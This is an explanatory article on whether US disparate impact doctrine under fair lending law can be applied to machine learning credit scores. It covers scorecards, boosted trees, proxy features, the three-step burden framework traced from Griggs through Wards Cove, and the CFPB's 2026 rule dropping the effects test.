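# Disparate impact in US fair lending law as a test for machine learning credit scores

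## How credit scores are built and what US law forbids

Disparate impact is a theory of discrimination in US law that lets a person challenge a practice that applies the same rule to everyone but disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the business can justify it. The Supreme Court accepted the theory for employment in 1971, and federal regulators extended it to lending later that decade. In lending, the challenged practice is often the use of a credit score, a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Many lenders now compute scores with machine learning models, which sometimes use thousands of facts about each applicant but exclude race and sex. It is unclear whether a court can apply a test first used for hiring requirements to these models, and much of the difficulty comes from how the models are built.

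### From past loans to a score

Before the late 1950s, loan officers judged each credit application themselves. Statistical scoring then spread from large stores and finance companies to the big banks, most of which used it by the end of the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Both methods can use the same information, but a loan officer tends to treat each requirement as pass or fail, so an applicant with too much debt is rejected whatever else is in the file. A score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another.

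To build a score, a lender gathers records of many past loans, including what it knew about each borrower when they applied and how the loan turned out. Repaid loans are called "goods" and defaulted loans are called "bads". Bads are scarcer, and the Federal Reserve gives a traditional rule of thumb that a lender needs at least 1,500 of them. At a default rate of 5%, that requires 30,000 loans.

Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, brought together 19 public datasets on default and warn that many public credit tables contain columns filled in after the outcome, such as the amount recovered from a defaulter. A model trained on those columns looks more accurate than any model a lender could use when deciding on a loan. Outcomes also take months or years to arrive, so a model in use always reflects earlier borrowers.

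In the older kind of model, the points-based scorecard, the builder turns each fact into a characteristic with a few ranges. Credit utilization, the share of available credit that a person is using, might have three: above 90%, between 50% and 90%, and below 50%. Each range carries a number of points, and the score is the total. The points come from a logistic regression, which fits this equation to the past loans:

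log(probability of repayment / probability of default) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a characteristic, and each b is its weight, chosen so that the equation best matches the recorded outcomes. Builders often replace the raw value of a characteristic with the "weight of evidence" for the range it falls in. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) defines this as the logarithm of the ratio of the range's share of all goods to its share of all bads. If 30% of goods but only 10% of bads had utilization below 50%, that range gets ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1.

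Characteristics overlap (people who miss payments often have high utilization too), so the regression weighs all of them together. A characteristic that predicts default well alone may add little to the others, while one with hardly any predictive power of its own can matter a good deal in combination. Because of the overlap, a typical scorecard has only eight to fifteen characteristics. The builder keeps those that still predict default on a hold-out sample of past loans not used in the fitting, then rescales the result to a range such as the FICO score's 300 to 850.

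The lender still has to set a threshold. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $900. At a default probability of 10%, the expected gain (0.9 × $100) equals the expected loss (0.1 × $900), so a lender that cares only about expected profit approves applicants below 10% and refuses those above it. A lender can also charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a US online lending platform where software made both the approval and pricing decisions, with no human involved.

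### What changes with boosted trees

A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no splits (is utilization above 62%? is the oldest account younger than 14 months?) and gives everyone who ends up on the same branch the same prediction. A boosted-tree model adds up many small trees, often hundreds. The fitting program builds the first tree, fits the second to the errors that the first left behind, fits the third to what remains after two, and so on. It shrinks each tree's contribution so that no single tree dominates:

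F(x) = F₀ + ν·h₁(x) + ν·h₂(x) + … + ν·h_M(x)

Here F₀ is a starting guess, h₁ to h_M are the trees, and ν, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.05. Nobody chooses the ranges by hand. The effect of one feature (the machine learning word for an input) can depend on the values of several others, since a branch may pass through splits on all of them. The model is harder to read than a scorecard, which fits on a page and lets an examiner see how much high utilization lowers an applicant's score. Kanziga and colleagues point out that a lender using hundreds of trees has no such table to give a regulator.

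Lenders accept this because the trees usually rank borrowers better. Ranking is commonly measured by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a better score to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid than to a randomly chosen one who defaulted. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a widely used dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, Kanziga and colleagues obtained an AUC of about 0.719 from a logistic regression and 0.775 from XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. The trees therefore put about 56 more of every 1,000 such pairs in the right order. This gain of about 5.6 points is slightly above the three to five points that Kanziga and colleagues cite from a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods.

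AUC depends on who is in the data as well as on the model. Coots and colleagues used all the risk variables that the online platform used, but reached an AUC of only 0.665 on loans the platform had funded, presumably in part because it had already rejected the applicants who were easiest to recognise as bad risks. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so it doesn't show who falls on which side of the threshold or which group they belong to.

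### Neutral features and proxies

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids credit discrimination. A feature is neutral if it does not state a protected characteristic. Utilization and postal code are neutral, though either may be correlated with race. Several neutral features together can carry information that none carries alone.

In an invented town, 200 women and 200 men apply for loans. The lender knows which side of town each applicant works on and whether the employer pays weekly or monthly. Two of the town's four large employers hire on short contracts, so their workers default more often. Women and men with the same employer default equally often.

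| Works in | Pay | Employer | Women | Men | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Monthly | Hospital | 90 | 10 | 8% |
| North | Weekly | Warehouse | 10 | 90 | 4% |
| South | Monthly | Car plant | 10 | 90 | 4% |
| South | Weekly | Care agency | 90 | 10 | 8% |

The north and the south each have 100 women and 100 men, as does each kind of pay. Guessing an applicant's sex from region or kind of pay alone is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss, but a guess based on both is correct nine times in ten.

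Suppose the lender trains a model on these default rates and refuses anyone above 6%. A scorecard with separate points for place and for pay cannot tell the applicants apart, because the default rate is 6% in both north and south and among both weekly and monthly paid workers, unless its builder thinks to add a characteristic for the combination. A tree that splits on place and then on pay recovers the default rates in all four rows. The lender then approves the warehouse and car plant workers, who include 180 of the 200 men and 20 of the 200 women. The data never included sex, so the lender cannot remove this disparity by deleting that field.

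The numbers are extreme, but they show why a lender cannot tell whether a model has a disparate impact by inspecting its features one at a time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, reports that lenders review individual features for obvious proxies and for high correlation with a protected characteristic. Place and pay would both pass such a review. Lenders also test outcomes for the models they consider riskiest.

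The word "proxy" can mean a feature that merely reveals a protected characteristic, or one that owes its weight in the model to standing in for that characteristic. In the invented town, place and pay are proxies for sex only in the first sense, because the model uses them for what they reveal about the employer.

The Federal Reserve tested whether characteristics used in credit scores were only standing in for race. Its staff linked the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people to demographic records from the Social Security Administration, built a scorecard from the credit records, and then refitted it on people of a single race. A characteristic that had only stood in for race should lose its weight in a sample where everyone has the same race. The scores hardly changed. However, Black and Hispanic people had substantially lower scores on average than non-Hispanic white and Asian people,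 even though the model did not include race.

The results for age were different. When the staff refitted the scorecard on a single age group, younger people's scores fell and older people's rose, because the length of a person's credit history had partly stood in for age. But length of credit history also predicted default among people of the same age, so dropping it would have made the scorecard less accurate.

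This is fairly reassuring about race in scorecards. But the Federal Reserve's model used 19 characteristics, all from credit records of 2003 and 2004, so it is weak evidence about a model with thousands of features from other sources and vastly more combinations of them. More recently, Coots and colleagues added estimates of race and sex to their reconstruction of the platform's model. AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so including those fields would hardly have improved the ranking. But the model without them was not equally accurate for every group. It underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers, an error in their favor, and overestimated that of women.

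### What the statutes forbid

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, one of the two most relevant federal statutes, forbids creditors to discriminate in "any aspect of a credit transaction". It originally covered only discrimination by sex or marital status, but Congress widened it in 1976. The U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition* now bars discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the good-faith exercise of rights under federal consumer credit law. Lenders may still use age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that an elderly applicant's age never counts against them.

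Regulation B implements ECOA. The Federal Reserve wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011. It applies to much more than the decision to lend. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page lists business credit, refinancing, standards of creditworthiness, and servicing and collection among the matters it covers.

The Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 applies to lending only where a home is involved. The U.S. Code's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023) covers loans to buy, build, improve, repair or maintain a dwelling, and any loan secured by residential property. Like ECOA, the FHA protects race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It also protects handicap and familial status (essentially, having children in the household), but not age or marital status. A mortgage applicant can therefore invoke both statutes, while an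 applicant for a credit card or an ordinary car loan can invoke ECOA but not the FHA.

A lender can break such a law in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender does this by putting sex into the model or by choosing a neutral feature in order to screen out women. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The lender's intent does not matter, but a gap in approval rates is not enough to prove disparate impact, because the practice may serve a legitimate purpose that the lender could not achieve with less harm. In the invented town, a disparate treatment claim would probably fail if the lender had no wish to exclude women. A disparate impact claim could at least get started, because the approval rates are 90% for men and 10% for women.

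Federal regulation stopped recognising disparate impact under ECOA in July 2026, when the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect. The rule removed the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and Black and colleagues note that the change does not resolve what ECOA itself prohibits.

### An invented lender

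A second invented example, closer in scale to a real lender, illustrates the dispute with numbers. The lender receives 10,000 applications, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, which differ in a protected characteristic such as race. Its machine learning model uses only neutral features and applies one threshold to everyone. Every approved applicant takes the loan.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
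|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 4,800 | 840 | 5,640 |
| Refused | 3,200 | 1,160 | 4,360 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 42% | 56.4% |

Of the 5,640 loans, 282 (5.0%) default. The adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is B's approval rate divided by A's, is 0.70. If the lender had approved group B at group A's rate, it would have made 1,200 loans to B instead of 840. The lender cannot tell from its records how the additional 360 borrowers would have repaid, because applicants who never got a loan have no repayment history on it.

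## The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Suppose that refused applicants from group B bring a disparate impact claim against the invented lender, whose AIR is 0.70. A court would take their claim in three steps:

1. The plaintiffs must prove that a specific practice, here the credit score, causes disproportionate harm to their group. If they fail, the lender wins.
2. The lender must justify the score by a legitimate business purpose. If it fails, the plaintiffs win, and they need not suggest what the lender should have done instead.
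3. If the lender succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm. If they fail, the lender may keep the score, disparity included.

Congress wrote roughly this procedure into employment law in 1991. In credit law, steps two and three are less certain, because neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has settled which side has to prove what.

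"Prove" normally means that one side carries the burden of persuasion. It must convince the judge or jury that its account is more likely true than not, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A side with only a burden of production has to put forward some evidence, and its opponent then has to do the persuading. Suppose the lender's statistician testifies that the score predicts default, the plaintiffs' statistician disputes this, and the judge can't decide who is right. The lender loses the case at that point if it has the burden of persuasion, but its statistician's testimony is enough if it has only the burden of production.

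### How employment law arrived at the steps

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company, a North Carolina utility, reserved its better-paid jobs for workers who had a high school education or passed two written tests. In that state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In another case, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included the company's tests. Justice John Paul Stevens cited these figures in his dissent from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that narrowed the doctrine.

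An appeals court had ruled for Duke Power because nobody had shown that the company intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Black employees, according to Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer therefore had to show that a requirement with a discriminatory effect bore "a manifest relationship to the employment in question".

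That gave courts what became steps one and two. Burger did not address what should happen when a requirement is useful to the employer but something less harmful would be just as useful. Later the same year, a federal appeals court addressed this in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* It reasoned that a practice is hardly necessary if an acceptable alternative exists, so it required the employer to show that none existed. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) recounts that three more appeals courts had adopted this rule by 1974.

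The Supreme Court set out the steps differently in 1975 in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, a case about a paper company that screened workers with a general intelligence test. The workers must first show that the tests select people "in a racial pattern significantly different from that of the pool of applicants". The employer then has to prove its tests are "job related". If it does, the workers may still point to other ways of selecting people that would meet its needs "without a similarly undesirable racial effect".

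Step three comes from this passage, though the Court mentioned it only in passing. The company had failed to prove its tests were job related, so the outcome did not depend on whether alternatives existed. Lower courts nonetheless made the passage their standard framework. The Court also cited *Lorillard* without disapproving of it, so in some courts employers still had to rule out alternatives at step two, even though workers could prove one at step three.

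The Court also said that alternatives matter because their existence would be evidence that the employer was using its tests as a "pretext" for discrimination. Black and colleagues object that a pretext is a cover for a bad motive, and motive is not supposed to matter in a disparate impact case. A lender that never knew of a fairer credit model has a good defense if alternatives matter only as a sign of bad faith, but not if they matter because the lender could have avoided the harm.

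*Wards Cove* made all three steps harder for plaintiffs. Two Alaskan salmon companies filled their canning lines largely with nonwhite workers and their other jobs largely with white ones. At one cannery, nonwhite workers held 52% of the canning jobs but were about 17% of new hires for medical jobs and 15% for office jobs. Five of the nine justices ruled that this comparison did not show a disparate impact. They said the workers should have compared the people hired for the other jobs with the people qualified for them, a group that might well include few nonwhite candidates.

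The workers also had to identify the hiring practice that caused the gap, such as nepotism or separate hiring channels. The majority feared that employers would otherwise have to answer for "the myriad of innocent causes that may lead to statistical imbalances". The Court had already held in 1982 that a single harmful practice can be unlawful even when the final workforce is balanced. By analogy, a lender with equal overall approval rates might still face a claim over a single rule, such as a minimum income that it applies before the score.

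The majority held that at step two it was enough for a practice to serve, "in a significant way, the legitimate employment goals of the employer". The employer only had to produce evidence of this, and the burden of persuasion stayed with the workers throughout. At step three, an alternative had to be "equally effective", and its cost was a factor in deciding whether it was.

The majority had to reinterpret its own precedents, because earlier opinions had referred to the employer's "burden of proof". It wrote that those opinions "should have been understood" to mean a burden of production. Stevens, writing for four justices, quoted in reply five decisions, beginning with *Griggs*, in which the Court had expected the employer to show, prove or demonstrate that a practice was related to the job. Stevens's reading fits the wording of those decisions better. *Albemarle*, for example, refers to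 the employer's "burden of proving that its tests are 'job related'", which is hard to read as a burden merely to offer some evidence.

Congress sided with Stevens on this point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The employer now bears the burden of persuasion in showing that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Plaintiffs can also win by demonstrating an alternative practice that the employer "refuses to adopt".

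For employment, Congress settled who has to prove an alternative, but not how good the alternative has to be. It told courts to apply the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. The Supreme Court had said very little about alternatives by then. It had usually decided its cases without reaching them, and when Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed the "equally effective" standard in 1988, only three other justices joined that part of the opinion.

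### From "job related" to "business need"

ECOA contains no three-step procedure. When Congress widened the statute in 1976, a Senate committee said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB quotes the committee's advice that *Griggs* and *Albemarle* should serve as guides, "especially with respect to the allocations of burdens of proof". The Federal Reserve relied on such reports when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977. Lawyers still dispute whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims.

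In 1985 the Federal Reserve added an official commentary to the regulation. Comment 6(a)-2 explained the effects test and remained the main federal text on how the test worked in credit until July 2026. Under its central sentence, as reproduced in Dodd Frank Update, ECOA could prohibit a neutral practice with a "disproportionately negative impact" on a protected group unless the practice met "a legitimate business need" that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" in a way that had a less disparate impact.

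The comment used the example of a minimum income requirement for an overdraft line of credit, which might exclude women and minority applicants more often than others. The Federal Reserve thought the requirement would probably be lawful if it had a "demonstrable relationship" to creditworthiness for the amount of credit involved.

This resembles the "manifest relationship" in *Griggs*, but "job related" and "business need" are different standards. Whether a test is job related depends on the work. Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". An employer usually shows this with a validation study, which is statistical evidence that the test measures abilities the job requires. A lender needs only repayment from a borrower, so the closest equivalent in credit is evidence that the score predicts repayment on the kind of loan in question.

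A practice can serve a lender's business needs without predicting whether an applicant will repay, for example by making applications cheaper to process, speeding up decisions or increasing profit. A lender that ranks people by expected revenue, and so prefers those likely to pay late fees, could plausibly claim a business need but would struggle to show anything like job-relatedness. In this respect, the credit wording is easier on defendants than the employment wording.

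The comment's limit on which needs count, however, could make a practice harder to justify than under Title VII. In Title VII, "job related" and "consistent with business necessity" describe the practice itself, and Congress dealt with alternatives in a separate clause. In the comment, the existence of a less harmful alternative bears on whether the lender has a valid justification at all. A lender with an accurate score might therefore fail to justify it if a slightly different score would have worked as well with less harm.

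Two settlements give some idea of how federal enforcers understood the phrase. Honda's and Toyota's finance companies had let car dealers mark up the interest rate on a loan and share in the extra revenue. Black and colleagues report that the CFPB, in consent orders of 2015 and 2016, found each markup policy "not justified by legitimate business need". It listed three possible replacements, all of which meant giving up some of that revenue, so it apparently did not regard extra income as a sufficient need. Because both cases settled, no judge had to decide whether the CFPB was right.

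### Who carries the burden in credit cases

The 1991 Act restored the employer's burden of persuasion, but only in employment cases. Its statement of purposes, reprinted in Open Casebook, includes guidelines for "disparate impact suits under title VII". The Act did not amend ECOA, so a lender can argue that *Wards Cove* still governs credit, and that it need only produce evidence of a business need, which the plaintiffs must then disprove. *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) supports this argument. The Supreme Court held there that *Wards Cove* still applied to age discrimination in employment, because Congress had amended Title VII in 1991 but not the age discrimination statute.

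Plaintiffs can reply by citing ECOA's own legislative history. In 1976, thirteen years before *Wards Cove*, the Senate committee recommended *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides to the burdens of proof. The lender's best answer is that the *Wards Cove* majority claimed to be explaining those cases rather than changing them. If *Griggs* had only ever required an employer to produce evidence, then the committee recommended that lighter burden.

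The plaintiffs' reading seems stronger because the committee could only have had in mind the opinions as they stood in 1976, which described the employer's burden as one of proof. But a committee report is weaker support than a statute, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point.

In December 1994, the Federal Reserve proposed a comment on credit scoring that could have cleared this up, but it later backed away. Under the proposal, neutral factors with a disparate impact would need a business necessity "with no less discriminatory alternative available". The Federal Reserve received nearly 100 letters on the wider set of proposals. According to the notice in the Federal Register (1995), commenters who discussed the effects test "uniformly expressed concern" about how the Federal Reserve had described the burdens.

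The final version of June 1995 had no such description. The Federal Reserve kept a warning that lenders could face challenges to neutral factors in credit scoring systems, called disparate impact "an evolving area of law", and promised to consider the burdens in future proposals. It also revised the first sentence of comment 6(a)-2 to note that Congress had codified the burdens "for such employment cases" in the 1991 Act. This could be read as a hint that lenders should follow the same rules or as a statement only about employment law.

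The comment was also unclear about who had to prove whether a less disparate alternative existed. Its wording was "the practice may be unlawful unless…", and a defendant who relies on an exception normally has to prove it. On that reading, the lender must prove at step two both that it needs the practice and that less disparate means could not meet that need. The reference to the 1991 Act suggests the opposite, since in employment cases the plaintiff has to demonstrate the alternative. Because of that reference, Black and colleagues think the comment puts the burden on the plaintiff.

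Federal agencies have disagreed about whether the lender or the plaintiff bears the burden of proof on less discriminatory alternatives. In August 1995, two months after the Federal Reserve dropped its proposal, the regulator of credit unions told them in a paper that a lender would have to prove that no such alternative was available. In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) placed the burden on the plaintiff in housing cases, reasoning that neither side should have to "prove a negative", and described this as consistent with ECOA. As late as 2020, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC, 2020) asked the CFPB to make the comment's language more straightforward.

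This could decide the invented lender's case. Suppose the lender proves that its score predicts default, and neither side offers evidence about other models. The lender loses if it had to rule out alternatives as part of its justification at step two, but the plaintiffs lose if they had to prove an alternative at step three. This lack of evidence is quite likely, because the lender holds the loan records and the means to train other models, while the refused applicants may not even have the data to measure the disparity.

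HUD's worry about proving a negative is reasonable, though. A lender can train only a tiny fraction of the models that its data would allow, so it can never show that every other model is worse. Courts that put the burden on defendants have not always had to demand that much. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a pizza company refused to employ delivery drivers with beards. The rule fell hardest on Black men, who more often have a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. The appeals court required the company to show "the lack of an effective alternative policy". The company failed because it could easily have made a medical exception, so the court did not need to consider every other possible rule. Black and colleagues would similarly ask lenders to prove that they had made a reasonable search for alternatives.

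The table compares the credit wording with Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, and with the housing rule that HUD adopted in 2013 and restored in 2023.

| Step | Employment (Title VII) | Credit (Regulation B until July 2026) | Housing (HUD's 2013 rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | Plaintiff proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact | Practice has a "disproportionately negative impact"; by analogy with employment, the plaintiff proves it | Plaintiff proves that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect |
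| 2. Justification | Employer proves that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity" | Practice meets "a legitimate business need"; unsettled whether the lender must prove this or only produce evidence | Defendant proves that the practice is "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests" |
| 3. Alternative | Plaintiff proves an alternative that the employer "refuses to adopt" | Less disparate means cannot "reasonably" meet the need "as well"; unsettled which side must prove it | Plaintiff proves that a practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve the same interests |

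The law in the credit column remains unsettled partly because so few plaintiffs have brought cases that would clarify it. Under the usual order of proof, a court reaches step three only if the plaintiffs have proved a disparity, the lender has justified its practice, and the two sides have not settled. Black and colleagues refer to a "paucity" of ECOA disparate impact cases of any kind. For the role of alternatives in credit, they rely mainly on Regulation B, guidance for bank examiners, and the Honda and Toyota settlements. A judge comparing two credit models under ECOA would have to take most of the law from employment and housing cases.

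## Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows the claim

A court would apply the three steps only if it first decided that ECOA allows disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this. Regulation B recognised the claim from 1977 until July 2026, when the CFPB's new rule took effect. Two groups of plaintiffs are now suing to overturn that rule.

The case against the claim is a short argument:

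1. A law against discrimination allows disparate impact claims only if its text refers to effects, or contains some other sign that Congress meant to reach them.
2. ECOA's text contains neither.
3. Therefore, ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination.

Supporters of the claim dispute both premises. They also argue that Congress made its intentions clear outside the text.

### The wording of the statute

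The focus on effects language comes largely from *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held five to four that the FHA allows disparate impact claims. The majority concluded from the employment cases that courts must accept such claims when a statute's wording covers "the consequences of actions" as well as the actor's intent, and when this fits the statute's purpose. The FHA makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. A landlord can make homes unavailable to a group without meaning to, so the majority took the phrase to cover effects.

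Strictly speaking, the majority explained when courts must accept the claim but did not say when they must reject it. The CFPB concedes in the preamble to its 2026 rule that a statute without effects language may sometimes allow the claim, but the agency looks for another signal in the text. The table compares ECOA with the provisions the CFPB discusses.

| Provision | Key words | Does it allow disparate impact claims? |
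|---|---|---|
| Title VII, section 703(a)(2) | "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" | Yes (*Griggs*, 1971) |
| Age discrimination in employment, section 4(a)(2) | The same phrase | Yes (*Smith*, 2005) |
| Age discrimination in employment, section 4(a)(1) | "otherwise discriminate against any individual" | No (*Smith*, 2005) |
| Federal aid to schools, section 706(d)(1) | "otherwise engaged in discrimination based upon race" | Yes (*Harris*, 1979) |
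| FHA on sales and rentals, section 804(a) | "otherwise make unavailable or deny, a dwelling" | Yes (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
| FHA on home loans, section 805(a) | "discriminate against any person in making available such a transaction" | Yes (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
| ECOA, section 701(a) | "discriminate against any applicant" | The Supreme Court has not decided |

ECOA's wording is closest to section 4(a)(1) of the age discrimination law and section 805(a) of the FHA. The Court read the FHA section to cover unintended effects and the age section not to. The CFPB compares ECOA with the age section because both are plain bans on discrimination, but so is the FHA section, which applies to home loans. It is hard to see why nearly the same words should cover unintended effects when a bank refuses a mortgage but not when it refuses a car loan.

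The CFPB answers that the Court gave almost no reason for its reading of section 805(a) beyond citing *Harris*. That case concerned a law that denied federal aid to school districts if they had a practice that "results in the disproportionate demotion or dismissal" of minority staff, or if they "otherwise engaged in discrimination". The first condition plainly referred to results, and the word "otherwise" tied the second condition to it. The CFPB infers that a ban on discrimination that doesn't mention effects can still cover them if closely connected wording indicates that it does.

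It finds such wording near section 805(a), in an exemption that lets property appraisers consider anything other than protected characteristics. An appraiser who values a house lower because of the local schools is not acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless if the FHA reached only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions instead let a lender, for example, ask about marital status for certain purposes or use age in a sound scoring system. Without these exemptions, such conduct could count as disparate treatment, so they have a use even if ECOA prohibits only disparate treatment.

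This distinction is plausible but has two weaknesses. Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it first enacted section 805, as the CFPB notes, so the exemption is only indirect evidence of what the original words meant. And if nearby effects language can widen a bare ban, it is odd that section 4(a)(2) of the age discrimination law did not widen section 4(a)(1), which comes directly before it.

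National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the earlier of the two lawsuits, makes the bolder argument that ECOA does contain effects language, in the words "on the basis of". Chief Justice Burger used those words in *Griggs* when he described barriers that "discriminate on the basis of racial or other impermissible classification", and Congress put them into ECOA three years later. The CFPB replies that Burger used "on the basis of" and "because of" without any apparent distinction. The reply seems right, because in ordinary English a lender that refuses people on the basis of sex has taken their sex into account.

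Commenters on the rule also cited ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional". They argued that some violations must therefore be unintentional. The CFPB thinks the phrase might distinguish degrees of intent, such as acting purposely and acting knowingly. A simpler answer is that ECOA also requires lenders to notify applicants they refuse, and a lender can fail to send a notice by accident, so the provision makes sense whether or not ECOA allows disparate impact claims.

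### What Congress intended

Supporters have a stronger argument from the legislative history. According to a comment that the CFPB summarises, Congress considered defining "discriminate" in the 1974 bill as making "any invidious distinction". A witness pointed to the broad standard in *Griggs* and warned that "invidious" might be read to require some degree of intent. The subcommittee removed the definition.

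The 1976 Senate report advised using *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. Congress re-enacted the whole of ECOA that year, so the members who voted for the present wording had the committee's explanation of it. This weakens opponents' objection that the committee was writing two years after Congress chose the words "discriminate against any applicant", and that the 1976 amendments only lengthened the list of protected characteristics.

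The more serious difficulty is that a committee report is not law. The CFPB faults the Federal Reserve for relying solely on such reports in 1977 without asking whether the statutory text supported them. It adds that the Supreme Court has never relied on legislative history alone to find disparate impact liability in a discrimination statute.

The lower courts have done little to settle whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted them in *Miller v. American Express* (1982). The Fifth Circuit also accepted them in 1987, but the Supreme Court vacated its decision on other grounds in 1989. The Sixth Circuit in 2005 and the D.C. Circuit in 2006 only assumed that ECOA allows the claim, and the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the statute has no effects language. Several district courts have also accepted the claim. The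 CFPB considers all these decisions weak because none closely analysed ECOA's text.

The majority in *Inclusive Communities* gave weight to the fact that, before Congress amended the FHA, all nine appeals courts to consider the question had accepted disparate impact claims under it. The majority reasoned that Congress had in effect approved this interpretation by leaving it alone. Supporters of disparate impact claims make the same argument about ECOA, which Congress amended in 1991 and again in 1996, when it encouraged lenders to test themselves for discrimination. National Fair Housing Alliance also cites two failed bills, from 1995 and 1997, that would have barred plaintiffs from relying on disparate impact statistics without evidence of intent.

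The comparison with the FHA is weak, because the appeals courts had reached no consensus for Congress to approve. However, Congress could hardly have overlooked Regulation B, which had openly recognised the claim since 1977. The failed bills show that some members knew about such claims and wanted to stop them, although a bill can fail for many reasons. In reply, the CFPB quotes a 2021 Supreme Court decision that warned against inferring approval from "isolated amendments" that leave most of a statute untouched.

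A judge who looks mainly at the enacted words will probably agree with the CFPB, though section 805(a) is the chief obstacle to that reading. The plaintiffs will probably persuade a judge who asks what Congress thought it was doing in 1976. The Supreme Court has moved a long way towards relying on the enacted words since 1971, which is the main reason to doubt that the claim would survive there.

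### The federal retreat

The new rule was part of a wider policy change. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Four months later, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, removed all references to disparate impact from its examination manual. According to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025), the agency would now look for discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment".

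The CFPB proposed its rule in November 2025 and gave the public 32 days to comment, a period that included Thanksgiving. Opponents included consumer groups, state attorneys general and members of Congress, while much of the support came from industry. Some commenters asked whether the CFPB had used AI on the proposal, and it said it had not. It then adopted the rule as proposed.

The rule changes Regulation B's treatment of disparate impact in three places. Section 1002.6(a) still lets a lender consider any information, as long as the lender does not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. But the CFPB replaced the section's statement that Congress had intended an "effects test" with one that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". It also rewrote comment 6(a)-2, which had explained the test. Under the new comment, ECOA covers neutral criteria only if they work as proxies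 "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

In its third change, the CFPB deleted a 1995 warning that plaintiffs could challenge neutral factors in a credit scoring system under the effects test. It kept a sentence saying that such systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment".

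Under the new wording, the lender in the invented town is liable only if someone can prove that it chose or used place and pay in order to exclude women. This may be especially hard to prove with machine learning. When someone building a scorecard adds a characteristic that combines place and pay, a court can ask about that decision. In a boosted-tree model, the fitting program finds the combination by itself, and perhaps no one at the lender knows it is there.

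The CFPB rests the rule mainly on the text of ECOA, but it also fears that disparate impact liability pushes lenders to take race into account, which might be unconstitutional, and discourages them from adopting policies that would expand credit. National Fair Housing Alliance objects that the CFPB identified no policy that a lender had abandoned for this reason. It also quotes a comment that praised disparate impact liability as part of a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination". The comment came from the Innovation Council, whose members include the online lender Upstart and the payments company Block. These companies are not neutral, but they are among those the CFPB says it wants to free from this liability.

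The CFPB discusses AI only briefly in the preamble. Many commenters argued that the effects test matters most for automated models, where intent is hard to establish. The CFPB replied that plaintiffs can still challenge proxies and pretexts as disparate treatment. It added that disparate impact liability may burden developers and users of AI and so hold back models that could expand access to credit. In any case, it regards the loss of the claim as "a choice of Congress" that it has no power to change.

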